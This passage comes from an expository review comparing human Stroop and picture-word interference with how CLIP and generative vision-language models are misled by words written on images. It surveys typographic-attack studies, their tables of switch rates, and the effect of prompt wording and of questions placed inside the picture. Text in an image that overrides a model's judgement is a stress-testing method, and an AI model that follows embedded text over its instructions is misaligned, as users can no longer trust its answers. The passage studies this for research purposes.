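Picture-word interference is the closest human counterpart to CLIP's trouble with mislabeled objects, because in both the word is separate from the object. In a typical experiment, people name twenty or more drawings, each with a word printed across it. The word can be almost any noun, whereas the color-word task uses only a few colors and words.

The two effects may still have the same cause. Starreveld and La Heij (2016) compared them in 42 people in *Picture-word interference is a Stroop effect*. Half named four colors and half named drawings of four mammals, with the name of another color or mammal printed in gray on top. The colors were shown as scrambled lines from the same drawings, so that the colors and drawings covered about the same area. When the word and target appeared together, a conflicting word slowed color naming by 61 milliseconds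 and animal naming by 72, compared with a row of Xs. Errors rose by 3.3 percentage points in both tasks.

The difference between 61 and 72 milliseconds was not statistically significant. Groups of 21 are too small to rule out a modest difference, but the results were also similar across the tasks when the word appeared slightly before or after the target. Starreveld and La Heij conclude that the usual color and picture experiments differ mainly in how many answers and categories they use.

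### How much of the interference comes from meaning?

In an experiment published in 1988, La Heij separated several reasons why a word might interfere with naming a picture. People named six pictures, three of fruits and three of body parts. Suppose a word is written over a picture of a pear. DOOR is a real word unrelated to the task. HAND belongs to the experiment's other category. LEMON is a fruit, like the pear, and CHERRY is both a fruit and one of the six answers. Comparing such words with each other and with a row of Xs shows how much each property adds to the interference.

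Robert Proctor's color-naming experiment from 1978 allows a similar breakdown:

| Source of interference | Picture naming (La Heij) | Color naming (Proctor) |
|---|---|---|
| Being a word rather than a row of Xs | 37% | 27% |
| Having a relevant meaning | 43% | 46% |
| Being one of the possible answers | 20% | 27% |

Of the 43 percent for pictures, 29 points come from the word belonging to any category in the experiment, and 14 come from it belonging to the same category as the picture. These two parts can't be separated in color naming because every answer is a color.

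Psychologists had known about this kind of gradient in the color task since George Klein's work in 1964. According to reviews that cite Klein, real words interfere more than invented ones, and color words that are possible answers interfere more than color words that aren't.

### An effect of 21 milliseconds

Richard Rosinski reported in 1977 that people take longer to name a list of pictures when the words on them come from the same categories as the pictures. Two years later, Stephen Lupker timed individual pictures and found a difference of 30 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 15, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

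*Picture naming in the context of semantically related distractors* (Bürki, Elbuy and colleagues, 2020) combined 162 comparisons in which the word appeared within 160 milliseconds of the picture. Words from the picture's category slowed naming by 21 milliseconds more than unrelated words did, with a 95 percent credible interval of 18 to 24 milliseconds. The effect is well established but small, at most 4 percent of the average naming time in any of these experiments. There was no sign of it when the word came 200 milliseconds or more before or after the picture.

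A word from the same category as the pictured object, such as "apple" on a picture of a banana, slows people down in naming it, but a word associated with the object in another way, such as "cheese" on a mouse, tends to speed them up. It isn't clear whether closer members of a category interfere more than distant ones. Bürki and colleagues describe one study in which interference fell as the words became less related to the picture, and another in which "whale" slowed the naming of a horse but "zebra" did not.

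Many of these experiments were too small to settle such questions. Of the 57 comparisons for which the researchers had the original data, most had less than an 80 percent chance of detecting a 21-millisecond effect. In the published version of the analysis, *What did we learn from forty years of research on semantic interference*, only timing and repetition changed the size of the effect. In one experiment, the effect fell from 69 milliseconds to about 20 over five showings of the same picture and word.

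### Choosing a word or holding one back

Psychologists disagree about why people take longer to name a picture of a dog when the word written over it is "cat" than when it is "chair". One explanation, lexical selection, is that the delay arises while people are choosing a word. Seeing a dog activates the idea of a dog, and some of this activation spreads to related ideas, including cats. The written word "cat" adds to this activation, so "cat" becomes a stronger rival to "dog" than "chair", which the picture doesn't activate. People can choose "dog" only once it is sufficiently more active than every rival, which takes longer when a rival is strong.

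The other explanation is response selection, in which the delay comes later. People prepare to say the written word almost automatically, and they have to discard it before they can say anything else. "Cat" takes longer to discard than "chair" because it is an animal and could plausibly have been the answer.

Delaying the response seems a good way to tell the two theories apart. If people see the picture a second before the word, they have time to choose a name, so any remaining interference should come from the later stage. Niels Janssen and colleagues found such interference in 2008, but several later attempts to repeat the result failed. Those failures favor lexical selection, though not decisively. Bürki and colleagues point out that the two theories make the same predictions about most of what experimenters have varied.

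CLIP doesn't prepare speech, so the second explanation can't apply to it directly. The first fits better, since CLIP also compares candidates with each other. But most versions of both explanations assume that a written word and a picture activate the same meanings, and researchers can test whether CLIP's image encoder works this way.

### 41,100 labeled pictures

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, took 274 photographs from two collections that neuroscientists use to study object recognition. They made 41,100 images by writing each of 150 words on a separate copy of each photograph. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named more specific ones, such as "dog". The words were red with a white outline and appeared in the middle of the picture, small enough to leave most of the object visible.

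CLIP then classified each image twice, once with the 12 broad labels and once with the 138 specific ones. The researchers counted a switch whenever CLIP's answer differed from its answer to the same photograph without a word on it. They also checked how often the new answer matched the written word. When the word and the labels were at different levels, they checked how often the answer fit the word, as "animal" fits "dog".

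| Labels CLIP chose from | Word on the picture | Answer switched | New answer matched or fitted the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 92.77% | 99.28% |
| Specific | Specific | 73.97% | 93.49% |
| Specific | Broad | 41.24% | 45.70% |
| Broad | Specific | 28.29% | 36.30% |

The last column gives percentages of the switched answers only. In the first row, CLIP switched to the written word for 92.77 × 0.9928, or 92.1 percent, of the images. If the calculation covered all 12 broad words on every photograph, this rate could be at most 11 out of 12, or 91.7 percent, because one of the words would already be CLIP's answer. Lemesle and colleagues therefore probably left out the matching words. They give no separate results for those words, so readers cannot calculate a congruency effect from their figures.

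A switch is also not necessarily an error, since CLIP's original answer may have been wrong and some photographs may have had no suitable label. But the switch rates are far higher than the error rate in people, who got 4.4 percent of the mammals wrong in Starreveld and La Heij's experiment when a conflicting name appeared with the picture.

### When the written word is one of the labels

CLIP switched much more often when the written word was one of the possible answers. When it was not, the rate fell from 93 to 28 percent with the broad labels and from 74 to 41 percent with the specific labels.

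CLIP's scoring explains this. Writing "dog" on a photograph of a car moves the image's embedding toward that of the label "dog". If "dog" is one of the available labels, it may score higher than "car". If the labels are broad categories, the word can only interfere indirectly, by raising the score of "animal", whose embedding is presumably less similar to the written word than the embedding of "dog" is.

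People show a weaker version of the same pattern, which psychologists call the response-set effect, as in Dunbar's experiment with animal pictures. In a 1987 picture-naming experiment, the effect was 17 milliseconds with two possible answers, 9 with four and −3 with eight, which suggests that it depends on short-term memory. CLIP still shows a large difference with 138 labels because it compares the image with every label without relying on short-term memory.

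The comparison isn't exact because the words on CLIP's list of labels also differed from the words off it in how specific they were. A cleaner test would use equally specific words and leave some of them out of the labels, just as color experiments compare "red" with "brown" when brown is not one of the ink colors.

The results for words that weren't on the list do show that CLIP uses the meaning of what it reads. When a specific word made CLIP switch to a different broad label, the new label fitted the word 36 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent if CLIP had picked at random from the other 11 labels.

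Some of the remaining switches probably had little to do with meaning. In a further test, the random string "mzwxnmsczp" changed CLIP's answer for 18 percent of the photographs. Two invented words based on "animal" ("atipol" and "alipil") did so for 27 and 28 percent, and "animal" itself for 58 percent.

### Related words did not cause more switching

Lemesle and colleagues tested whether related words interfere more, using Word2Vec to measure relatedness. Word2Vec gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts in a large body of text. For each image, they calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors for CLIP's original answer and the written word. If related words interfere more, the similarity should be higher for the images where CLIP switched.

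It was about the same for switched and unswitched images in all four conditions. The researchers repeated the analysis with several other versions of CLIP and several different prompts, and still found no difference. Similarity in spelling made no difference either. They concluded that CLIP's interference, unlike people's, doesn't depend on how the word and the picture are related.

Word2Vec is a poor match for the human experiments. It tends to give high similarity scores both to members of the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", and to words that occur together, such as "dog" and "leash". In people, words from the same category slow picture naming, while words that occur together with the picture's name tend to speed it up. Even if CLIP behaved exactly like a person, the two effects could partly cancel, and this test might find no effect.

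Counting switches also discards a lot of information. With broad words and broad labels, CLIP switched for 93 percent of the images, so related words could hardly raise the rate further. CLIP switched more often when it had classified the original picture with low confidence, so differences in how recognizable the photographs were could also have hidden a small effect. The human effect is a difference of a few hundredths of a second in response time, and researchers would probably have missed it if they had recorded only whether people gave a different answer.

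Relatedness could also work in both directions at once. As a simplification, suppose that writing a word on a picture adds a fixed amount to the similarity score of each label. CLIP will switch from "dog" to the written word if

boost to the written word − boost to "dog" > original lead of "dog" over the written word

As an invented example, suppose that "dog" originally leads "cat" by 0.04 and "truck" by 0.10, and that writing either word boosts its own label by 0.12. If "dog" gets no boost, "cat" ends up 0.08 ahead of "dog" and "truck" only 0.02 ahead, so the related word interferes more, as it does in people. But the written word "cat" may also boost "dog", because the two labels have similar embeddings. If that boost is 0.06, "cat" ends up only 0.02 ahead, the same as "truck". An equal switching rate therefore doesn't prove that CLIP ignores the relationship between the word and the picture.

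### Are written and pictured animals alike inside CLIP?

Lemesle and colleagues also compared the image vectors of every pair of photographs in the larger collection of 156, using the same dissimilarity measure as Teker and colleagues. Without words, photographs from the same broad category formed clusters. When the researchers wrote "animal" on all the photographs, the vectors became more alike, but the clusters remained. Writing "person" instead had much the same effect.

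They argue that if CLIP represented the word "animal" in the same way as a pictured animal, the word should have affected the animal photographs differently from the rest. I don't find this part very convincing. Adding the same word to every photograph probably shifts all the vectors in a similar direction, which would leave the differences between them largely intact. So the clusters could remain even if the word moved every photograph's vector toward those of pictured animals.

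In an appendix, the researchers made a second, more informative comparison, between photographs that had a word on them and the original photographs. If written and pictured animals were alike, a car with "animal" written on it should have become especially similar to photographs of animals. They saw no sign of this, although they describe only a visual pattern and don't report a measured difference.

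Goh and colleagues' multimodal neurons seem to contradict this conclusion, because they respond both to a thing, such as a spider, and to its written name. Goh and colleagues concentrated on one mid-sized version of CLIP. Lemesle and colleagues also tested that version and got the same results as with the others.

Both results could be right because one concerns single neurons and the other concerns whole vectors. A neuron can respond to both written and pictured spiders even if most other neurons respond to only one of them, so the whole vectors could still be quite different. Goh and colleagues also found a few neurons that respond mainly to spelling, including one for the ending "-ing", and suspect that these help CLIP represent text it can't fully read.

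Five months after Lemesle and colleagues' study appeared, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) measured the overlap more directly in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*. They made plain images of written category names, such as "playground", and matched photographs to them using only CLIP's image encoder. Without the text encoder, a match has to come from something the photograph and the image of the word have in common.

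| Photographs | Guessing | Matched to image of the written name | Matched to ordinary text label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (365 categories) | 0.3% | 15.6% | 37.3% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 0.1% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The image encoder does far better than chance, so written and pictured concepts can't be completely separate. But it does much worse than CLIP does with ordinary labels.

CLIP can also read without using meaning. Given an image of a nonsense string, it picked the right string from 20,000 candidates 62 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for real words. The projection that Materzyńska and colleagues applied to CLIP's embeddings came in two versions, one trained to keep reading and one to remove it:

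| Task | Original CLIP | Reading removed | Reading kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match images of real words to text | 76.3% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Classify ordinary photographs | 56.7% | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| Classify photographs with a word added | 33.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% |

The projections can remove almost all of the reading while lowering performance on ordinary photographs by about six points. This fits the evidence from blocking CLIP's reading heads that reading is mostly separate from object recognition. It can't show that the two abilities don't overlap at all, because the training deliberately pushed them apart.

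CLIP is therefore better described as having mostly separate representations of words and pictures, with some overlap, than as having no shared representation. Psychologists usually assume that these representations overlap more in people, but their theories are about meaning, and people presumably also store a word's spelling separately from what the object looks like.

### Newer tests of related words

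At least one later study of a contrastive model found that a word's effect depends on the picture it is written on. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, wrote 579 category names on ImageNet photographs that an OpenCLIP model had classified correctly. The model made more errors when the word was closer to the original photograph in the model's embedding space.

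This differs from the 2022 result partly because the measure is different. Word2Vec compares two words, whereas the newer study compares a word with a particular photograph in the model's embedding space. That is close to measuring how far the wrong label was behind the correct one before anyone added the text. A label that was already near the top should need less help from the text to be chosen. But the researchers caution that closeness in the embedding space is not always closeness in meaning, so their result isn't clear evidence of a human-like effect either.

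Similar labels also reduce accuracy more than random ones in generative models. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues, 2024) tested four such models on photographs of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. Average accuracy was 52.9 percent without text, 36.4 percent with a random label from the same collection and 25.9 percent with the most similar label.

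Even the random labels named other things of the same general kind, such as another flower on a picture of a flower, so the study tested no unrelated words. It also can't separate the effect of similar meaning from that of similar appearance, because a model that has trouble distinguishing two flowers may rely more on the text. The four models are also old.

A better test would vary meaning and appearance separately. A banana and an apple are both fruit but look different, while an orange and a basketball look similar but belong to different categories. Researchers could write the name of each object in a pair on a picture of the other and record how much every label's score changes. They would also need unrelated words of similar length, and associated words such as "peel" to check whether these help CLIP as they tend to help people.

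People could take the same test. Lemesle and colleagues chose the color and outline of their lettering partly with human experiments in mind, but nobody seems to have published one using their images. Until someone does, the comparison between people and CLIP relies on results from different pictures, words and measures.

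## Does changing the task or the instruction reduce the interference?

The size of the Stroop effect in people depends on how they answer. Conflicting words barely slowed Durgin's participants when they pointed at the ink color instead of naming it. Pressing keys helps less than pointing, but it consistently produces smaller effects than speaking, according to *The loci of Stroop effects*, a review of where in the mind the interference arises.

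The interference does not depend on speech, though. *Is handwriting constrained by phonology?* cites Gordon Logan's finding that people took 155 milliseconds longer on incongruent words than on congruent ones when they spoke, 138 when they pressed keys and 214 when they typed the answer. Typing uses the fingers, as pressing keys does, but like speaking it requires people to produce the color's name.

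Augustinova and colleagues looked for the source of the difference by comparing a row of Xs with several words, all shown in a color such as green. Unlike the Xs, "dog" adds a second task, reading. "Sky" also brings the wrong color to mind. "Blue" does both and is also one of the possible answers. All three steps added time when people spoke, but only the second and third clearly added time when people pressed keys.

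One possible reason is that a speaker can say only one word at a time, so the written word and the right answer compete to be spoken, while each key has its own finger. Another is that preparing to speak makes people sound out the written word. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

CLIP always answers by matching a picture to a text, which may favor written words. Researchers could make the task closer to pointing by comparing the picture's embedding with those of plain color patches, without using the text encoder. None of the CLIP studies covered here tried this on conflicting color words.

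### Frequent conflict and clear instructions

People also show less interference when conflict is common. Logan and Jane Zbrodoff reported this in 1979, and other researchers have often confirmed it. For example, the congruency effect is smaller when 75 percent of stimuli are incongruent than when 25 percent are. The usual explanation is that frequent conflict leads people to pay less attention to the words or more to the colors.

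That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also varies from word to word within a list. If BLUE usually appears in a conflicting color and RED usually appears in red, BLUE interferes less. People can't prepare for BLUE before they see it, so they must either adjust very quickly once they recognize it or have learned which ink color to expect with it.

An instruction lets people give the right answer, but it doesn't remove the interference. In Stroop's experiments, the instruction alone determined whether the conflict added 6 percent to people's time (when they read the words) or 74 percent (when they named the ink). People told to name the ink nearly always do so correctly in the end, but they don't stop reading the words. A prompt that worked as well for CLIP would raise its score on images with conflicting words from about 20 percent to over 90.

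### What a prompt can change in CLIP

A little algebra shows why this is hard. Suppose that the embedding of each label is the sum of a part *t*, which comes from the sentence and is the same for every label, and a part *d*ₖ, which is specific to label *k*:

*v*ₖ = *t* + *d*ₖ

Ignoring the lengths of the vectors for now, the lead of label *k* over label *j* for an image *u* is

*u* · (*t* + *d*ₖ) − *u* · (*t* + *d*ⱼ) = *u* · (*d*ₖ − *d*ⱼ)

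Adding "the ink color is" to every label may make all of them fit the picture better, but a shared improvement cancels out when the labels are compared, so it can't change which one fits best. The added wording can help only by changing the part of the score that is specific to each label. This is possible because the text encoder processes the whole sentence together, so "red" may contribute something different after "written in" than after "the text says".

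In an invented example, each embedding is a vector of three numbers. The first is positive for the written word RED and negative for BLUE, the second is positive for red ink and negative for blue ink, and the third represents colored lettering in general. The word RED in blue ink has the embedding (0.6, −0.3, 0.5), so the number for the word is twice as large in magnitude as the number for the ink. The first two numbers in the embedding of the label "red" are the negatives of those for "blue".

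| Sentence | Shared part | Specific part of "red" | Score for "red" | Score for "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0, 1) | (0.2, 0.2, 0) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| More emphasis on lettering | (0, 0, 2) | (0.2, 0.2, 0) | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Labels lean toward ink | (0, 0, 1) | (0.1, 0.3, 0) | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Doubling the shared part raises both scores but leaves "red" 0.12 ahead. Only the last sentence changes the answer, because it makes the difference between the labels depend more on the ink. In practice, CLIP also divides by the vectors' lengths. This wouldn't change the winner here, because the two label vectors in each row have equal lengths. If the lengths differed, the shared part could have some influence.

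The algebra limits only how a prompt can work. How much the prompt can help depends on what the text encoder learned and on whether the image's embedding contains the relevant information in a form that comparison with the labels can detect.

### Five sentences about a colored word

Arias and colleagues compared five wordings on their images with colored backgrounds:

| Text around the color name | CLIP named the word | Background | Ink |
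|---|---|---|---|
| "The word is written in … font" | 59.5% | 38.0% | 2.35% |
| "The color of the background is …" | 59.6% | 38.6% | 1.69% |
| "My favorite word, written in the color …" | 61.0% | 37.0% | 1.98% |
| None | 77.1% | 21.8% | 1.07% |
| "The text says …" | 85.2% | 14.0% | 0.81% |

Changing the wording of the sentence shifts the share of word answers by up to 26 percentage points. But when CLIP stops answering with the word, it almost always answers with the background color, even if the sentence is about the lettering. A sentence about the font and one about the background give nearly the same results. These sentences seem to make CLIP favor visible color in general, and the background has more of it than the lettering. According to Arias and colleagues, Goh and colleagues used the third sentence for CLIP's first Stroop test in 2021.

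Changing the prompt helps CLIP much more when the picture contains no text. For pictures of a colored shape on a background of a different color, CLIP gave the shape's color only 20 percent of the time when the labels were bare color names, but 83 percent of the time when they were sentences of the form "The color of the object is …". The wording of the labels can therefore direct CLIP to one part of a picture, at least when that part is a solid shape.

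Describing the ink color in a full sentence helps CLIP only modestly, even when a white background removes the competing color. On Teker and colleagues' 90 incongruent images, CLIP chose the ink color 18 times with full sentences and 3 times with bare color names.

### Telling CLIP what the word is

Lemesle and colleagues had more success with their labeled photographs. Their original prompt was "a photo of a …", which could refer to either the picture or the word. They tried six sentences that specified which one, and a seventh that included the written word. For a photograph with "dog" written on it, the seventh sentence's label for "car" described the word "dog" in a red font over a picture of a car.

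The table shows how often adding a word to a photograph changed CLIP's answer in the two conditions where the written word was also a possible answer.

| Prompt | Broad words and labels | Specific words and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 74.0% |
| Three about the picture | 86.5–91.3% | 62.7–69.7% |
| Three about the word | 95.5–96.8% | 78.0–88.2% |
| One naming the written word | 34.3% | 34.9% |

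Describing the task helped by at most 11 points, but naming the written word cut switching by more than half. Naming the word made little difference when it was not among the labels. The rate fell from 41 to 35 percent for broad words and rose from 28 to 31 percent for specific ones. Naming the word therefore removed most of the advantage a word gets from being a possible answer, but left the more general disruption.

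This result doesn't follow from the simple algebra, because the named word is in every label and its contribution should cancel. A likely explanation is that a second mention of a word adds less than the first. Suppose that including "dog" in a label adds 0.12 to the label's similarity with a picture containing that word. With the original prompt, only the "dog" label gets this increase. The new prompt puts "dog" in every label, so the "dog" label contains it twice. If the second mention adds only 0.02, the "dog" label's advantage over the others shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02. The study did not test this explanation, and differences in vector length could also contribute.

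Someone has to read the word in an image before writing a prompt that names it, whereas people in a Stroop experiment don't need to be told which word to ignore. But CLIP reads color words almost perfectly, so a program could use it to identify the word first and then add that word to the labels for a second round. This would be easy to try with labels like "the word red in blue ink".

### Putting the instruction into the picture

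In *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022) pointed out that a text prompt can't change CLIP's image embedding. They collected photographs that each had two correct labels answering different questions, such as the name of the main object and a word visible in the scene, and recorded which label CLIP scored higher.

Adding a phrase about the intended task to both labels changed CLIP's preferences, but not reliably in the intended direction. In the comparison of objects with text, a phrase about text increased text answers by 11 percent, but a phrase about objects reduced object answers by 9 percent. In the comparison of objects with actions, the phrase about objects reduced object answers by 37.5 percent.

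Menon and colleagues then kept CLIP's weights fixed and learned a small addition to its visual input for each task. In one version this was a border of pixels around the photograph, and in another it was an extra vector fed into the image encoder. Each task used the same addition for every photograph.

CLIP preferred the object label for 99.5 percent of new photographs when given the extra vector for objects, and the text label for 99.2 percent when given the one for text. Without an extra vector, it preferred each label about half the time. The extra vector resembles the task unit in Cohen and colleagues' network because it is added early enough to affect how the encoder processes the picture.

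However, the test was easier than it looks because CLIP had to choose between two correct labels of different kinds, such as a noun for the object and a verb for the action. An addition that moved every embedding toward verbs would help CLIP choose actions without making it any better at recognizing them. That shortcut wouldn't work on a Stroop image, because the right and wrong answers are both color names. Learning an addition for ink color would therefore be a harder and more informative test.

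### "What color is the word?"

An instruction has more chance to work in generative models, but an unclear question can produce answers that look like interference.

Teker and colleagues asked several models, "What color is the word in this image?" InstructBLIP named only the ink color for 28.9 percent of the incongruent words. BLIP-2 named both colors for 31.1 percent, with answers such as "The word BLUE is written in red". Such answers are complete, since the question is ambiguous, but they were scored separately from correct answers. GIT named neither color for 18.9 percent of the images.

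The paper describes the question in two incompatible ways. It calls the wording "intentionally underspecified", but later counts ink answers as correct because the instruction "explicitly asks for the ink color". It also compares the ambiguity to what people experience in a Stroop task, but Stroop's students faced no such ambiguity because the experimenter told them which task to do.

*From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) made an even vaguer request, asking for one word describing the color in the image. The color the word named, the color of its letters and the background color were all different, and any of them would be a reasonable answer. The paper acknowledges that this differs from the instructions people receive in Stroop tests. A model's answer shows which color it favors, as CLIP's answers to bare labels do, but not whether it can follow an instruction to name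 the ink.

It would help to ask people the same vague questions without telling them about the Stroop task. If many of them also answered with the written word, the same answer from a model would be weak evidence of interference.

### Eleven tries with one model

For Qwen2-VL, Teker and colleagues used clearer instructions. One told the model to ignore the written word and give only the ink color, and it named the ink for 31.1 percent of the incongruent words. A shorter question that didn't mention ignoring anything raised this to 60.0 percent. They then tested nine prompts, including these six, given here without their instructions about the answer format:

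| Instruction | Ink color named |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image." | 88% |
| "Return only the ink color shown in the image." | 83% |
| "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" | 58% |
| "State the ink color of the letters." | 37% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% |

These percentages probably include the ten congruent images, since the researchers showed the model all 100 images and every result is a whole number. If the model got those ten right, its scores on conflicting words alone would range from about 16 to 97 percent. The fourth question repeats the earlier shorter one, but its score would be 53 percent instead of 60, so some of the variation may not come from the wording.

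The top score shows that Qwen2-VL can see and report the ink color despite the conflict, so many of its failures must come from how it uses the question. Teker and colleagues conclude that specific, unambiguous prompts work best, but "State the ink color of the letters" is at least as specific as the question that scored 97 percent. No simple rule seems to explain the ranking.

They also suggest that telling the model to ignore the word may draw attention to it. The evidence for this is thin, since another prompt that asked for the color of the ink, "not the written word", scored 45 percent, better than some prompts that don't mention the written word.

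Larger models can follow a similar instruction perfectly. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested 13 open models on pairs of colored words. The instructions were to name both inks in order, and included the sentence "Do not read what the words say." The 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL were 100 percent accurate in every condition. Qwen2-VL has about 7 billion parameters and is a generation older, so the improvement could come from size, training or the fuller instructions. Hu also cautions that the models may have differed in how well they understood the task.

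Larger models seem to show less interference even when the task has no images. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models and people a text-only Stroop task. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6 percent on congruent trials to 55.5 percent on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6 to 92.5 percent. In models with at least 27 billion parameters, interference was only about 9 points greater than in people. However, there were only nine models of that size, and they read about the ink colors instead of having to see them.

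### Moving the question

Where the question appears can matter as much as its wording. In *What Color Is the Text?*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 16 generative models, running the commercial ones in April and May 2026. They asked "What color is the text?" either in the prompt, as usual, or in black letters inside the picture, near the colored word. In the second case, they prompted the model to answer the question in the picture.

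Their "easy" pairs combined a word and an ink of clearly different colors, while the colors in their "hard" pairs were more alike. These are the percentages of answers that named the written word:

| Model | Easy, question in prompt | Easy, question in picture | Hard, question in prompt | Hard, question in picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
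| GPT-4o | 0 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 44.5 | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 78.5 |
| Qianfan-VL-8B | 5.0 | 80.5 | 11.0 | 83.5 |

When the pairs were easy and the question was in the prompt, these models rarely or never answered with the word. The hard pairs are less clear evidence of interference, because the word may be a fair description of the ink, as "crimson" is for carmine.

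Moving the question from the prompt into the picture made the smaller open models answer with the written word much more often, but had much less effect on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Zhao and colleagues argue that an ambiguous question can't be the cause, because the same wording caused little interference in the prompt. But moving the question creates a new ambiguity, because a picture containing "What color is the text?" and then "Bronze" looks like a question with its answer already filled in. "The text" could also refer to the question itself, which is black.

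Correct answers were rare everywhere, averaging 6.3 percent with the question in the picture. The benchmark has 59 color names, including "glaucous" and "verdigris", and marks "blue" wrong when the answer is "denim". Qwen3-VL-8B named 8.5 percent of plain patches correctly under this scoring, but all of them when the test used eleven basic colors. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the 59 names into eleven color families and left out pairs from the same family, average accuracy rose to 38.4 percent. Models still answered with the color the word named 21.6 percent of the time.

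A stricter check used only pictures whose ink color a model had named correctly when the question was in the prompt. When the question was moved into the picture, five open models answered with the written word for about 52 percent of these pictures (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 67 percent). Since the models had already named these colors correctly, a limited vocabulary can't explain why they switched to the written word.

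### Warning the model about the trick

Zhao and colleagues also tried three additions to the prompt on the easy pairs, with the question still in the picture. One was an instruction to ignore the text and report only the ink. Another was an instruction to identify the ink and the word separately before answering. The third was a warning to "watch for Stroop tricks", with an explanation of the conflict.

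| Answers naming the written word | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 4B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 44.5% | 36.5% | 66.0% |
| Ignore the text | 27.5% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Identify each separately | 13.5% | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Warning about the trick | 4.0% | 15.5% | 9.5% |

All three additions, including the one about ignoring the text, helped every model. This is further evidence against the idea that mentioning the word generally makes interference worse. The additions also made it clearer which color the question was about, which may explain part of the improvement.

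The warning did little to improve accuracy, though. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose only from 0.5 to 3.0 percent, and 93 percent of its answers with the warning named neither the word nor the exact ink color. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the warning mostly replaces one kind of error with another. That may be too pessimistic for a model that can name all eleven basic colors, since many of those "errors" could be answers like "blue" for denim. They did not report how the warned models scored by color family, so it's unclear how often the models named roughly the right color once they stopped naming the word.

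## Can models slow down, adapt or keep to the instruction?

People can follow an instruction to name the ink color partly because they take longer when the word conflicts with it. They also handle a conflict better just after another one, and they can keep naming ink colors for as long as an experimenter asks. Psychologists treat all of this as cognitive control, the ability to favor information relevant to the task over a stronger competing response.

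Researchers who have looked for these abilities in generative models disagree about what they found. One group argues that control emerges as models get larger. Another argues that the transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all such models, has no mechanism for it.

### Making people answer too early

Ordinary response times are a rough guide to how long a conflict takes to resolve. As Wang and colleagues explain, one person may answer fast and accept some mistakes while another waits to be sure, and habit or hesitation can add time unrelated to the task. In the forced-response method, people must answer exactly on a signal, so they can't choose when to respond. The experimenter varies how long before the signal the stimulus appears. A stimulus shown 300 milliseconds before the signal gives them 300 milliseconds to process it.

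When there are two possible answers, people who have less than about 200 milliseconds to respond are guessing, and they get half the answers right. With about 200 to 400 milliseconds, they do worse than guessing on incongruent stimuli because the wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. Their accuracy recovers when they have more time.

The same dip appears when people choose their own speed. In the flanker task, people identify a symbol in the middle of a row and ignore the symbols on either side. Stins, Polderman and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional accuracy in response interference tasks*, sorted answers by response time. Accuracy on incongruent rows was below chance for answers given in under 400 milliseconds, but conflict had no effect on accuracy for answers slower than 600 milliseconds.

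A simple model shows where the dip comes from. Suppose that control determines the answer with probability *c*, and is then always right. When it doesn't, the distracting information determines the answer with probability *w*, and otherwise the person guesses. Then

congruent accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)/2)

incongruent accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *w*)/2

With invented values for an early, a middle and a late moment:

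| Time available | *w* | *c* | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Some | 0.6 | 0.1 | 82% | 28% |
| Plenty | 1 | 0.95 | 100% | 95% |

Someone who couldn't see the stimulus would score 50 percent in both columns. A score well below that means something is pushing the person toward the wrong answer, so researchers look for the same dip in models.

### What could stand in for time in a model?

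CLIP processes every image in the same number of steps, so the closest equivalent to interrupting it is to examine its intermediate layers. In the OpenCLIP models that Hufe and colleagues examined, reading happened in the late layers, so the intermediate layers would probably contain more information about a pictured object than about the word written on it. In people, the distracting answer comes before control does. The order in CLIP could be different for ink colors, though, since those tests used labeled objects.

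Generative models can vary more in how much computation they use. They write their answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes roughly one more pass through the network. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can therefore use more computation on one question than on another. The number of reasoning tokens is probably the best counterpart to response time, because it can change from question to question for the same model.

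The length of a model's reasoning does rise with difficulty in several text-only tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a study of seven reasoning tasks in which this length correlated with people's response times, with coefficients from 0.34 to 0.89. Squaring these coefficients shows that the two measures share 12 to 79 percent of their variation. The paper also cautions that such correlations don't show that people and models solve the problems in the same way.

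Question length could explain some of the agreement, since people take longer to read long questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) statistically controlled for question length and still found a clear correlation for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model.

The extra tokens also seem to help. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), models judged logical functions of a growing number of inputs. Reasoning models wrote more as the problems grew and stayed close to perfect, while models that had to answer directly soon fell toward chance or zero. In BombRush, a task in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), several models wrote less as time ran short, although they wrote more in the harder, timed versions than in the easiest one.

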